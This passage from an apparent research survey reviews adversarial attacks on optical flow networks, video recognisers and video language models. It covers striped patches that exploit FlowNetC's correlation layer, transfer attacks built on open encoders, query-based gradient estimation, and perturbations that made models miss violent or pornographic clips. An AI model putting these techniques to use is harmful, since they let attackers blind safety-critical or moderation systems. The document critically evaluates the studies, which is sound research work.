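Koren tested how well frame-specific attacks on a single class of object, here vehicles, transfer between five networks: HD3, PPAC, VCN, RAFT and LiteFlowNet. Let $V$ be the unattacked flow, $V'$ the attacked flow and $T$ the set of $N$ vehicle pixels in an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels. The attacker maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{T}|V'-V|_1 \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{HW-N}\sum_{\text{not } T}|V'-V|_1 .$$

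The second part is the consistency term, weighted by $\alpha$. In the "global" version, the attacker may change every pixel of the first frame, by an average of 0.004, or about one brightness level out of 255. When the attacker had full access to the networks, adding the consistency term made this attack 60% stronger on vehicles and reduced the change elsewhere by 60%, on average across the five networks.

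Surprisingly, penalizing changes to the background strengthened the attack on the vehicles. For a given size of perturbation, the best attack on the vehicles alone must damage them at least as much as any attack that also has to spare the background, so the search without the penalty must have stopped well short of the best attack. That search took only about two signed-gradient steps. It started from random noise added to the flow, because the loss otherwise has no useful gradient at the start. A longer search might remove the penalty's advantage.

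Koren then applied each network's perturbations to the other networks. For RAFT, the consistency term made the global attack 44% stronger in this black-box setting, but it made little difference when the attacker could change only the vehicles' pixels. The transfer gain could simply follow from the stronger attack on the surrogate, which had improved by a similar amount. Perturbations transferred especially well between HD3 and PPAC, which share most of their architecture.

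Koren also fed the attacked flow to an algorithm that estimates the time until the camera would collide with each visible surface, and compared the error in this time with the score from methods for detecting attacks. One method shifts the second frame back by the predicted flow and checks how well it matches the first. Two others smooth the attacked frame and check how much the flow changes. At the same detection score, the consistency term made the error in the collision time up to three times as large.

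In Koren's example, the attack shortened the estimated time to collision for a vehicle, which might make a car brake for no reason. The study's error measure treats underestimates and overestimates alike, although overestimates are usually more dangerous. The perturbations in this test also came from the attacked flow networks' weights, so the result shows that errors in flow carry over to the collision estimate, but not that an attacker without the weights could cause them.

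### Few recent transfer tests

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test transfer between flow networks. Recent studies mostly attack each network directly. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* uses RAFT's own gradients, and *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* queries RAFT and PWC-Net separately. The benchmark by Oei and colleagues covers image corruptions, not attacks. The 57 checkpoints that Agnihotri and colleagues collected would allow a far larger transfer matrix, but their main findings concern accuracy, reliability and generalisation.

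The cross-network figures above therefore include no design newer than GMA, from 2021. The newer networks may share a weakness. Scheurer and colleagues found high-frequency noise in the patches they optimised against a filter combined with RAFT, GMA or the later FlowFormer, and this noise resembles the fine patterns that transfer between RAFT and GMA. But they made a separate patch for each network, so the resemblance is the only evidence.

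### Why the patch works on FlowNetC

Ranjan and colleagues tried to explain their results with their Zero-Flow test. They pasted the patch onto an image of random noise and gave a network two identical copies of the result, so the correct flow was zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the encoder spread the patch's influence across the whole image and the decoder amplified it. PWC-Net predicted large false motions at coarse resolutions, with or without the patch, but largely corrected them at finer ones. Ranjan and colleagues concluded that encoder-decoder networks are vulnerable to the attack and that pyramids help networks resist it.

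Schrodi and colleagues found a counterexample. FlowNetS is an encoder-decoder with no pyramid, yet a 102-pixel optimised patch at the worst position raised its error only from 14.33 to 17.35 pixels. The same attack raised FlowNetC's from 11.50 to 52.66. The main difference between the two networks is that FlowNetC has a correlation layer, which compares the frames explicitly. If $g_1(x)$ is the list of features that the encoder computes at position $x$ in the first frame, and $g_2$ is the same for the second, the layer computes

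$$c(x, d) = g_1(x) \cdot g_2(x+d)$$

for many candidate displacements $d$. A high score suggests that the point at $x$ has moved by $d$.

To test whether this layer was responsible, Schrodi and colleagues ran FlowNetC on frames with a patch of random noise and saved each part's output. They then put an adversarial patch in the same place and ran the network again, but replaced one part's output with the saved version.

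| Output replaced | Error against the true flow (pixels) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.95 |
| Encoder, just before the correlation layer | 11.31 |
| Correlation layer | 12.67 |
| Connection that bypasses the correlation layer | 28.36 |

Restoring the correlation layer's output removes nearly all the damage, while restoring the bypass, the other route out of the encoder, removes none. This comparison is more informative than replacing the encoder's output, which was bound to work because everything later depends on it. It is also stronger evidence than the Zero-Flow test, because it comes from changing the suspected cause instead of only observing the features.

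The optimised patches contained repeated shapes, which suggested how they disrupt this layer. Suppose a row of pixels repeats the values 1, 1, 0, 0. The row looks the same when shifted by four pixels, so displacements of 4 and 8 match as well as 0. This is a form of the aperture problem, long known in optical flow, in which an algorithm can't determine how far a repetitive surface has moved when only a small part of it is visible. In FlowNetC, many displacements score highly, and the later layers spread this ambiguous signal into the surrounding image.

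Before the correlation layer, each FlowNetC feature has a receptive field of only 31 by 31 pixels, which can fit inside a 102-pixel patch and contain only the patch's pattern. The receptive fields of PWC-Net and RAFT are 631 and 106 pixels wide, so they also include some of the scene around the patch, which helps to identify the right match.

However, the size of this window can't fully explain RAFT's resistance, because a 153-pixel patch is wider than the window yet does hardly more damage than a 102-pixel one. Schrodi and colleagues note that RAFT also compares every position with every other and pools the results, which effectively widens its view.

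### A patch designed by hand

If repetition is the cause, an attacker should not need to optimise the patch. Schrodi and colleagues filled a circle with thin vertical black and white stripes and pasted it at many positions on a grid in each KITTI image. The table shows the error against the true flow for patches 102 pixels across. "Worst" means the most damaging grid position in each image.

| Network | No patch | Stripes, median position | Stripes, worst | Optimised patch, worst |
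|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 | 52.66 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.08 | 21.63 | 12.40 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 14.64 | 20.10 | 17.35 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 23.28 | 27.46 | 27.47 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 | 18.08 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 | 8.48 |

On FlowNetC, the stripes do almost as much damage as the optimised patch. Thicker stripes weaken the effect, and vertical or horizontal stripes work better than diagonal ones. Other colours work too, though sometimes less well.

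On FlowNet2, FlowNetS and RAFT, the stripes do more damage than the patch computed from the network's weights. An attacker with the weights could also have used stripes, so the optimiser failed to find better patches that were available. The gap is largest for FlowNet2, whose error more than doubles under the stripes, so the white-box test made it look much safer than it is.

Finding the worst positions required the network's output and the true flow for every image, so the median position better indicates the effect of placing the stripes blindly. At the median position, FlowNetC's error still doubles, but RAFT's falls slightly. RAFT's error can fall because the correct flow under the patch is zero, which RAFT can estimate easily.

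Some of the damage at the worst position may also come from the patch hiding part of the scene. The table has no plain patch for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the rise in RAFT's error from 5.86 to 8.69 pixels is due to the stripes.

### Repairing FlowNetC and weakening RAFT

Schrodi and colleagues tried to remove the weakness. Their Robust FlowNetC has more layers before the correlation layer, with smaller filters, which widens the receptive field from 31 to 103 pixels. They also trained it with most of RAFT's newer training procedure. Its error is 9.95 pixels on unaltered frames, compared with 11.50 for the original, and 13.08 pixels with the stripes at the worst position, compared with 46.12.

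The new training procedure could account for some of this improvement, so comparing variants of the network is more useful. Variants with larger receptive fields generally had lower worst-case errors. The two with 5 by 5 filters instead of 3 by 3 were more vulnerable than expected from this trend, which suggests that receptive field size is not the only factor.

Another experiment spaced out the points that each filter samples, which widened the network's receptive field without adding layers. With the widest spacing, the worst-case error was 23.4 pixels with an optimised patch and 23.3 with a patch of random noise. The optimised patch had therefore lost almost all its advantage over noise, and most of the remaining damage probably came from hiding the scene. But this network was much less accurate, with an error of 18.81 pixels on unaltered frames.

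Schrodi and colleagues also tested the explanation in reverse, by trying to make RAFT vulnerable. They replaced its encoder with FlowNetC's and removed its context encoder, a separate branch that supplies information about the first frame without matching it to the second. The table gives the errors with and without the 102-pixel striped patch.

| Version of RAFT | No patch | Stripes, worst position |
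|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.86 | 8.69 |
| No context encoder | 6.88 | 10.09 |
| FlowNetC's encoder | 5.84 | 10.50 |
| Both changes | 6.33 | 19.12 |

The patch adds 2.8 pixels of error to the original RAFT, 3.2 when the context encoder is removed, 4.7 when FlowNetC's encoder is used, and 12.8 with both changes. A small receptive field does serious harm only when the context encoder is also missing. Schrodi and colleagues call the correlation layer the root cause, and the evidence supports this well for FlowNetC. In RAFT, a second source of information about the scene seems able to make up for ambiguous matches.

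Repetition may also affect how noise transfers. Schrodi and colleagues computed universal perturbations for PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC that contain clearly visible repeated patterns, but they did not test whether these patterns cause the damage. The PCFA transfer matrix therefore still lacks an explanation as well supported as the one for patches.

### Knowledge in place of access

An attacker can print the striped patch without the network's weights or outputs, a surrogate network, or any video frames. By the usual definitions this is a black-box attack with the least possible access, yet on FlowNetC it comes close to the white-box result. An attacker who knows how a type of network fails can therefore do without access to the particular network under attack.

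Schrodi and colleagues did gain that knowledge through access to FlowNetC. They noticed the repetition in patches optimised with its weights, and located the fault by replacing its internal features. Anyone can now use the result without repeating this work. A threat model that lists only what the attacker can reach on the day of the attack omits such published knowledge. To judge the danger from stripes, a developer needs to know whether the network belongs to a family with this weakness, and keeping the weights secret does not reduce that danger.

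An attacker who knows only the mechanism can use the stripes to cause errors but can't make a network output a chosen flow field. In the published experiments, that required access to both the weights and the frames. Developers can also use knowledge of the mechanism to remove the weakness, as in Robust FlowNetC.

An attacker who can see the network's output can use it to improve on a simple pattern. *BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks flow and depth networks with a patch that starts as vertical stripes in random colours. The program picks a small square within the patch, favouring areas where the patch already causes large errors. It then tries a batch of random changes there and estimates a gradient from how each one affects the output. The attack needs no surrogate, but every query must return the full flow field, which few products provide. The paper also measures damage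 relative to a plain black patch in the same place, which separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the scene.

### Are classical methods robust?

Ranjan and colleagues describe classical flow methods as robust to patch attacks. Their evidence is that one patch, optimised against two neural networks, failed on these methods. The patch also failed on all three pyramid networks, including one of the two it was optimised against. Ranjan and colleagues never optimised a patch against LDOF or EpicFlow, so by the standard researchers apply to defences, the classical methods are largely untested.

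Classical methods should be somewhat robust because they have no learned decoder to amplify a local disturbance, and their smoothness rules tie ambiguous pixels to their neighbours. LDOF correctly returned zero flow over a patch that was stationary relative to the camera.

The aperture problem also affects classical methods, because stripes are ambiguous for any algorithm that matches brightness, but Schrodi and colleagues tested their striped patch only on networks. Classical methods also assume brightness constancy, which the infrared attack deliberately violates by making its lights brighter in one frame and dimmer in the next. That attack was also tested only on networks. When Inkawhich and colleagues transferred adversarial noise from FlowNet2 to action recognisers that use the classical methods TV-L1 and Farneback, accuracy fell substantially when the noise was stronger, though random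 noise might have had a similar effect.

Classical methods may well resist patches better than FlowNetC does, but testing this requires attacking them directly. The search in *BadPart* could run on LDOF or EpicFlow without modification, because it needs only the flow field and no gradient.

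## Transfer between video recognition models and to video language models

Attacks on optical flow transferred best between networks with similar designs. Action recognisers and video language models often also share trained weights, because many developers start from the same few open networks and retrain only part of them. An attacker can download one of these networks and use it to attack a product built on it without seeing the rest of the product.

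### From shifted clips to single images

A perturbation can fit its surrogate so closely that it fails on every other model. Temporal translation, an early method for avoiding this in video, shifts a clip in time by several different amounts, computes a gradient for each shifted copy and averages the gradients, so changes that help only at one exact alignment mostly cancel out. Wei, Chen and colleagues, who also developed temporal translation, report in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (2021) that it transfers better than methods borrowed from image attacks but takes more computation. It also needs a video model as the surrogate.

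Their Image-to-Video attack needs only a network that classifies photographs, and it handles each frame of a clip separately. For a frame $x$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{g(x+\delta)\cdot g(x)}{\|g(x+\delta)\|\;\|g(x)\|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 16 ,$$

with pixel values on the 0–255 scale. Here $g(x)$ is the output of one of the network's middle layers, a long list of numbers that record how strongly various patterns appear in different parts of the frame. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the original and attacked lists. The chosen layers output no negative numbers, so it runs from 1, when both frames contain the same patterns in the same proportions, down to 0, when they have none in common. If the original features are (3, 4, 0), attacked features of (0, 4, 3) score 16/25 = 0.64 and attacked features of (0,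 0, 5) score 0. The attacker needs neither the clip's label nor a network that knows anything about actions.

The attack can transfer from an image network to a video recogniser only if both detect similar patterns in their early layers. To check this, Wei and colleagues ran 400 clips through image networks and video recognisers and compared the features. The features were somewhat similar, although the researchers had picked the image layers that matched best. As the attack lowered the similarity score in an image network, the score in a video recogniser also fell, with a correlation close to 1. The success rates are better evidence, because a correlation does not measure how far the video features moved.

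Wei and colleagues tested six recognisers on clips that all six had classified correctly. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

| Image network used | Kinetics-400 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.2 | 42.7 |
| SqueezeNet | 54.3 | 38.6 |
| VGG-16 | 55.3 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.0 | 62.0 |
| All four together | 77.9 | 65.7 |

The attack's main figures, 77.88% and 65.68%, are for all four image networks together, but ResNet-101 alone comes within four points of both. All six recognisers are built on 3D versions of ResNet, with 50 or 101 layers. Wei and colleagues trained them from scratch on Kinetics, so they did not inherit ResNet-101's weights, but the attack is still transferring between related designs. Results from the other three image networks better indicate what an attacker could expect against an unfamiliar recogniser.

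Attacks computed on the four image networks together also did better than attacks computed on two of the three video recognisers that Wei and colleagues tried as surrogates. On Kinetics, attacks computed on the third recogniser, TPN-101, did better than those computed on the image networks. Wei and colleagues suggest that Kinetics contains more motion information, which image networks cannot capture well.

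### An open encoder inside the target

Some developers who build on an open video encoder freeze its weights and train only a small network to interpret its output, while others also fine-tune the encoder. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the Transferable Video Attack, which requires only the encoder's weights and the video. The attacker never queries the developer's product and does not know its task or training data.

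The attack normally changes no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. It uses up to 20 signed-gradient steps to increase the sum of three terms, all computed from the encoder's vectors for the frames. The first is the distance between the original and attacked vectors. The second, the contrastive term, rises when an attacked frame matches the originals of other frames better than its own original. The third, the temporal term, rises when neighbouring attacked frames become less alike.

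Lu and colleagues first attacked four systems that find actions in long videos, using the original VideoMAE encoder as the surrogate. The table gives each system's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the right actions at the right times. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the iterative signed-gradient attack I-FGSM, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones.

| System | Encoder | No attack | MI-FGSM | Transferable Video Attack |
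|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Frozen | 50.40 | 6.73 | 0.12 |
| TriDet | Frozen | 49.85 | 6.77 | 0.44 |
| DyFaDet | Frozen | 49.85 | 7.02 | 0.29 |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.17 | 19.18 | 4.07 |

MI-FGSM, which only pushes the vectors away from their original values, accounts for most of the drop in the average score. The contrastive term accounts for nearly all the rest. Adding the temporal term to the other two lowers the average only from 1.42 to 1.23, so the attack's treatment of time contributes little to its effect.

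Lu and colleagues present the attack as needing no access to the victim's parameters. This is misleading for the three systems with a frozen encoder, because the attacker has the exact weights of the encoder that turns video into features and can measure how far those features move. Only the smaller network that processes the features is hidden, so the attack is gray-box. It is also gray-box against AdaTAD, although fine-tuning has made the attacker's copy of the encoder inexact. Against a commercial model with an undisclosed encoder, the attack is black-box because the open encoder is only a surrogate.

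In the other 23 of the study's 24 tasks, Lu and colleagues asked language models multiple-choice questions about videos. An attack succeeds here if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The table gives the average success rates in per cent, again with the 8-level limit.

| Encoder attacked | Language model | Benchmark | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Transferable Video Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
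| LanguageBind | VideoLLaVA | MVBench | 29.5 | 25.8 | 42.1 |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | MVBench | 33.7 | 51.5 | 52.8 |
| LanguageBind | VideoLLaVA | SEED-Bench | 33.3 | 3.8 | 53.9 |
| Q-Former | VideoChat2 | SEED-Bench | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.4 |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | SEED-Bench | 36.9 | 59.1 | 61.4 |

The new attack clearly beats the better of the two simple attacks only on VideoLLaVA. With the other pairs, it leads by one to two points. Knowing that a product withstands the simple attacks gives a developer some reassurance, but an attacker who knows the encoder can change roughly half the answers with a simple attack. The effect also varies widely by task. On VideoLLaVA, the new attack changed 79% of correct answers about fine-grained actions and 8% of those about navigation from a first-person view.

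Lu and colleagues also used SigLIP to attack two commercial models, doubling the limit to 16 levels. On action recognition questions, the attack changed 48.8% of correct answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% from GPT-5 mini. These results come from at most 100 clips, and the study did not compare the attack with random noise of the same size. The results apply only to those versions of the models, since later versions may have a different encoder or process video differently.

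### One generator against seven language models

Optimising a perturbation separately for each frame is slow for long videos. In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a generator, a network that takes a frame and returns a perturbation in one pass. Their surrogate was InternVL-2.5-1B, a small open language model that accepts images and video. They trained the generator to make correct answers less likely and to change the features in both the surrogate's vision encoder and a separate image classifier trained to resist attacks.

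The training began with LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images, followed by conversations about images and then videos. Zhang and colleagues consider the first stage crucial for transfer because the collection resembles the training data of potential targets. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to that data but benefits from knowing roughly what it contains.

They tested the generator on MMBench-Video, in which another language model grades free-form answers against reference answers. The limit was 16 levels.

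| Target | No attack | Best earlier attack | CAVALRY-V | Fall under CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 12% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.59 | 8% |
| QwenVL-2.5 7B | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 14% |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 6% |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 10% |

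Zhang and colleagues report that CAVALRY-V improves on the best earlier attacks by an average of 22.8%. This percentage is based on the drops in score, which total 1.13 points across the seven models for CAVALRY-V and 0.92 for the earlier attacks. CAVALRY-V lowered the unattacked scores by about 10%, and the earlier attacks lowered them by 8%. The two commercial models lost as large a share of their scores as the open ones, so keeping their weights secret gave them no visible advantage here. InternVL2.5 8B was not the most affected model, although it belongs to the same family as the surrogate.

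The lead on GPT-4.1 mini is 0.01 points, too small to mean much. Scores within single categories are also erratic. In one reasoning category, Gemini's score rose from 1.30 to 1.70 under the attack.

Models may be able to answer some questions without the video. In one example, the attack made a model identify a Mercedes-Benz as a Fiat, but the model still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly, probably from stored knowledge. Questions like this keep the score above some minimum even if the attack destroys all the visual information. A test with a blank video would measure that minimum. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a 10% fall means the attack destroyed a little of the visual information or a lot.

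X-Transfer was the best or joint best earlier attack on six of the seven models. It is a single fixed pattern, which Zhang and colleagues downloaded from its developers and added to every frame. It lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score almost as much as the generator did. An attacker who can alter a live video feed could add this pattern without seeing any frames in advance, which the frame-specific attacks on optical flow cannot do. The generator also would not have to wait for the next frame, because it handles one frame at a time. Zhang and colleagues report that it can perturb videos several minutes long within seconds, but they tested it on stored files.

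### What "zero-query" means

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "zero-query" attack on video. The attacker takes gradients from an existing action recogniser, either C3D or I3D, without querying the target or training a surrogate. In this report's terms, this is a transfer attack with a ready-made surrogate.

The attacker picks any video and uses Farneback's algorithm to find the frame with the most motion. One backward pass through the recogniser, modified to discard negative gradients, gives a map of the details in that frame that most influenced the recogniser's output. The attacker multiplies the map by a strength $\alpha$, normally 0.4, and adds it to every frame of the clip under attack. The method uses no repeated optimisation, and the attacker can reuse one map for many clips.

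The paper's headline success rates of 70% to 74% are for a source and target with the same architecture and training dataset. The two are probably the same trained network, which would make this a white-box result. Success falls to between 64% and 68% when only the architecture differs, and is between 64% and 70% when only the dataset differs. Tang and colleagues did not report a test in which both differed, which is the situation an attacker would usually face with an unfamiliar product.

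Success rates fall so little between architectures that much of the effect might come from any visible disturbance. The choice of pattern still matters, because maps from a randomly chosen frame distorted the clips about as much as those from the frame with the most motion, but succeeded on only 53% to 62% of clips. Since that is still more than half, testing a random pattern with the same distortion would show how much of this remaining success is due to the surrogate.

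The attack strength $\alpha$ matters more than the choice of surrogate. The attack succeeds on 19% to 30% of clips at $\alpha = 0.1$ and on 95% to 97% at $\alpha = 1$, where the picture is obviously damaged. The intermediate results are harder to interpret. For C3D on UCF-101, the paper's image-quality figures correspond to a typical change of about 9 brightness levels at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 32 at $\alpha = 0.8$. Under the paper's formula, doubling $\alpha$ can at most double the change, so something else probably differed between the two settings.

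Tang and colleagues also added the maps to 60 clips of violence, crime or pornography and asked two open language models whether the clips contained such material. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video missed 70% to 78% of them. The paper gives no miss rate for the unaltered clips, but the models missed only 8% to 20% under the weakest of the other attacks in the same test, so they could probably recognise most of the material in the unaltered clips.

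### Between the file and the model

Frame selection, resizing and compression can each weaken a perturbation before it reaches the model.

*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of selecting frames. Uniform sampling takes frames at fixed intervals. Similarity-based sampling starts with more frames and drops those that look alike. Prompt-guided sampling keeps the frames most relevant to the user's question. An attacker who does not know the question cannot predict which frames a prompt-guided model will use.

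CAVALRY-V and FeatureFool perturb every frame, so any frame that reaches the model is perturbed. FeatureFool uses the same pattern each time, so shuffling the frames lowers its success rate only to 62–66%. An attack that depends on how neighbouring frames relate is more likely to fail, because the frames that reach the model may be seconds apart in the original video.

Lu and colleagues tested their own attack against such changes by dropping, shifting, smoothing and resampling frames. ActionFormer's score under attack rose from 0.12 to 10.6, and AdaTAD's rose from 4.07 to 24.7, nearly half its unattacked score. When the attacker averaged over similar changes while computing the perturbation, the scores fell to 7.7 and 18.9. Processing helped AdaTAD, the fine-tuned system, more, perhaps because the attack on it was weaker to begin with.

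After selecting frames, many models merge or discard some of the vectors that represent them, a step called token compression. Zhu and colleagues found that content confined to a small part of every frame could be lost at this step. They did not test small adversarial perturbations, but a patch might be lost in the same way, while noise across the whole frame would be harder to discard.

Resizing can weaken or remove a perturbation, depending on its pattern. Suppose a perturbation alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 8 levels. If software halves the width of the image by averaging pairs of pixels, the changes cancel out. A coarser pattern, with four raised pixels followed by four lowered ones, survives at full strength. Enlarging an image weakens the perturbation much less, because it adds pixels between the existing ones.

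*BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) reports a possible example of this. It attacks video world models, which take one picture and a series of user controls and generate a video of what follows. These models start from noise and remove it step by step. The attack alters the picture so that the model takes steps that are too small, leaving noise in the generated video. Shen and colleagues computed perturbations on each of two models, Astra and Matrix-Game 2.0, then resized the perturbed pictures and tested them on the other model. The table shows the quality of the generated frames, where higher is better.

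| Attack computed on | Tested on | Resizing | Original picture | Attacked picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | Astra | Enlarged | 0.553 | 0.515 |
| Astra | Matrix-Game 2.0 | Shrunk | 0.659 | 0.645 |

The attack transferred modestly to Astra and hardly at all to Matrix-Game. Attacks computed with full access lowered the same measure by about 0.18 on Astra and 0.21 on Matrix-Game, but on different and larger sets of images. Shen and colleagues think that resizing probably disrupted the perturbations. This is consistent with the weaker transfer to Matrix-Game, for which the images were shrunk from 832 by 480 pixels to 640 by 352. Matrix-Game is also unlikely to be the more robust model, since more kinds of full-access attack worked on it than on Astra.

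But the perturbations computed on Astra may also exploit details that Matrix-Game lacks. One could separate the two explanations by shrinking Astra's attacked pictures to the smaller size, enlarging them again and returning them to Astra. If the attack still worked, resizing would not be the cause. Shen and colleagues did not report such a test, and they tested transfer on only ten pictures.

Compression can remove fine patterns too. When Shen and colleagues saved Astra's attacked pictures as JPEG files at quality 75, frame quality rose from 0.506 to 0.670, close to the 0.690 of unattacked pictures. The similarity between the first and last frames recovered much less, from 0.701 to 0.715, compared with 0.813 without an attack. Compression therefore removed most of the perturbation's effect on frame quality, but the perturbation still changed how the generated video ended.

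### Faults in measuring transfer

The literature on transfer is much larger for image classification, but attacks there have not always been compared fairly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attacks, tested them under common settings, and found that some failed to beat established baselines. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each network misclassified for four attacks from one of their comparisons, all computed on ResNet-50 with a limit of 16 levels. GRA is a more recent attack that averages gradients from many points around the image.

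| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single signed-gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

I-FGSM succeeds almost every time on its surrogate but transfers worse than a single-step attack, so success with full access does not reliably predict transfer. The reported transfer rate also depends heavily on the target model. I-FGSM's success rate is nearly five times as high on VGG-16 as on ViT. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, while ViT is a transformer, which compares patches of the image with one another. Wei and colleagues' six recognisers all had ResNet backbones, so it is unclear how well their attack would work on video transformers.

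In the last column, the adversarially trained network misclassifies about 40% of images under each of the first three attacks, even though the attacks differ greatly in strength. It would probably have got most of these images wrong anyway, but the measure counts them as successful attacks. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by using only clips that the recognisers had classified correctly, and Lu and colleagues by counting only answers that had been correct before the attack.

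A model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to the adversarial pattern. Random noise might change it, and a commercial model might answer differently when asked the same question twice. Of the video studies discussed here, only *BadWorld* measures damage from random noise. Noise with the same mean and variance as the attack lowered frame quality on Astra from 0.690 to 0.680, while the attack lowered it to 0.513. This suggests that noise alone explains little of the full-access attack's effect. However, noise might explain much of the fall of only 0.014 when perturbations were transferred from Astra to Matrix-Game. Zhang and colleagues used random noise only to check whether perturbations follow the motion in a video, and did not report how the noise affects the models' answers.

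Comparing success rates also requires the same limit on how much an attack can change the video. Lu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels against open models and 16 against commercial ones, so the drop in success on commercial models understates the advantage of knowing the encoder.

Comparisons between attacks can also be uneven. When Zhang and colleagues compared CAVALRY-V with other attacks, they gave random targets to one competing attack that was designed to produce chosen outputs. They limited another to one perturbation per second of video because it was slow. Both choices are reasonable, but they may explain part of CAVALRY-V's lead.

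All the transfer results above for video recognisers and video language models are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives a wrong or worse answer. This is enough for an attacker who wants a moderation model to miss something, since a model that no longer recognises the content will tend to answer "no". But an attacker who wants the model to report a particular event that never happened needs a perturbation that moves an unseen model's features towards a chosen meaning, and none of these video studies measures how often such a perturbation transfers.

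## Query experiments on video recognition

In a transfer attack, the attacker has to guess how the target model will respond to an altered clip. An attacker who can submit clips to the model and see its outputs can instead measure how the outputs change, and use those measurements in place of a gradient. This kind of query attack needs no surrogate model and can aim for a chosen wrong label, but it may take thousands of queries to produce one adversarial clip.

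### A gradient from paired answers

The obvious way to estimate a gradient from queries is to change one input value at a time. A clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels in three colours has 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values. Nudging each value up and then down takes about 1.2 million queries for each gradient, and the attacker needs a new gradient at every step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead change all the values at once, using a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). Let $F(x)$ be the loss that the attacker calculates from the target's answer to a clip $x$. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, with an independent normally distributed number for each value, and submits both $x+\sigma u$ and $x-\sigma u$, where $\sigma$ is small. Subtracting the two losses cancels $F(x)$ and the effect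 of curvature, which leaves

$$F(x+\sigma u) - F(x-\sigma u) \approx 2\sigma\, (u\cdot\nabla F).$$

Dividing by $2\sigma$ gives the slope of the loss along $u$. The attacker multiplies this slope by $u$ and averages over $n$ random directions:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

The entries of $u$ are independent with variance 1, so $\mathbb{E}[uu^{\mathsf T}]$ is the identity matrix and the average tends to $\mathbb{E}[uu^{\mathsf T}]\,\nabla F = \nabla F$.

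Suppose the input has two values and the true gradient is (3, −1). The slope along (1, 1) is 2, which contributes (2, 2), and the slope along (1, −1) is 4, which contributes (4, −4). Their average is (3, −1), the true gradient, because two directions at right angles cover both values. The estimate is poor when there are far fewer directions than values. With $n$ directions and $d$ values, its cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/d}$, or 0.006 for 24 pairs of queries on the clip above. An attack can still succeed with such estimates, because the errors of successive steps are largely unrelated, while the small correct parts add up over many steps.

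### Scores and labels

The loss is easy to calculate if the target model returns a probability for every label. Many services return less, so Ilyas and colleagues tested three levels of access on an image classifier. The attacker tried to make the classifier return a particular wrong label and could change each pixel value by at most 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels out of 255.

| The target returns | Success rate | Median queries |
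|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

If the model returns only the top label and its probability, the attacker has to start from a picture that already has the wanted label, then bring it closer to the original picture while keeping that label on top. If the model returns no probability, the attacker adds slight random noise to the picture 50 times and counts how often the wanted label stays on top. Each score then takes 50 queries instead of one, which explains most of the last jump in the table.

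Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries. OPT picks a direction and uses binary search to find how far the input must move that way before its label changes. This distance usually varies gradually with the direction, even though the label changes abruptly, so the attacker can estimate the distance's gradient. Measuring the distance to one part in a thousand takes about ten queries. Sign-OPT avoids most of these by using a single query to check whether a slightly different direction would change the label at a shorter distance.

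Papers on video also use the same terms for different levels of access. *VideoPure* (2025) reserves "black-box" for attackers who receive nothing from the target and calls access to the target's outputs "soft black-box".

### V-BAD

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presented V-BAD, which combines transfer with queries, as the first black-box attack on video recognisers. At each step, three public image networks provide a direction of change for every pixel. The attacker divides each frame into an 8 by 8 grid of blocks and uses NES to estimate one weight per block from 48 queries to the target. For a clip of 32 frames, this reduces the search to 2,048 numbers. The attacker then multiplies the directions in each block by its weight and takes a signed-gradient step, so only the sign of the weight affects the result.

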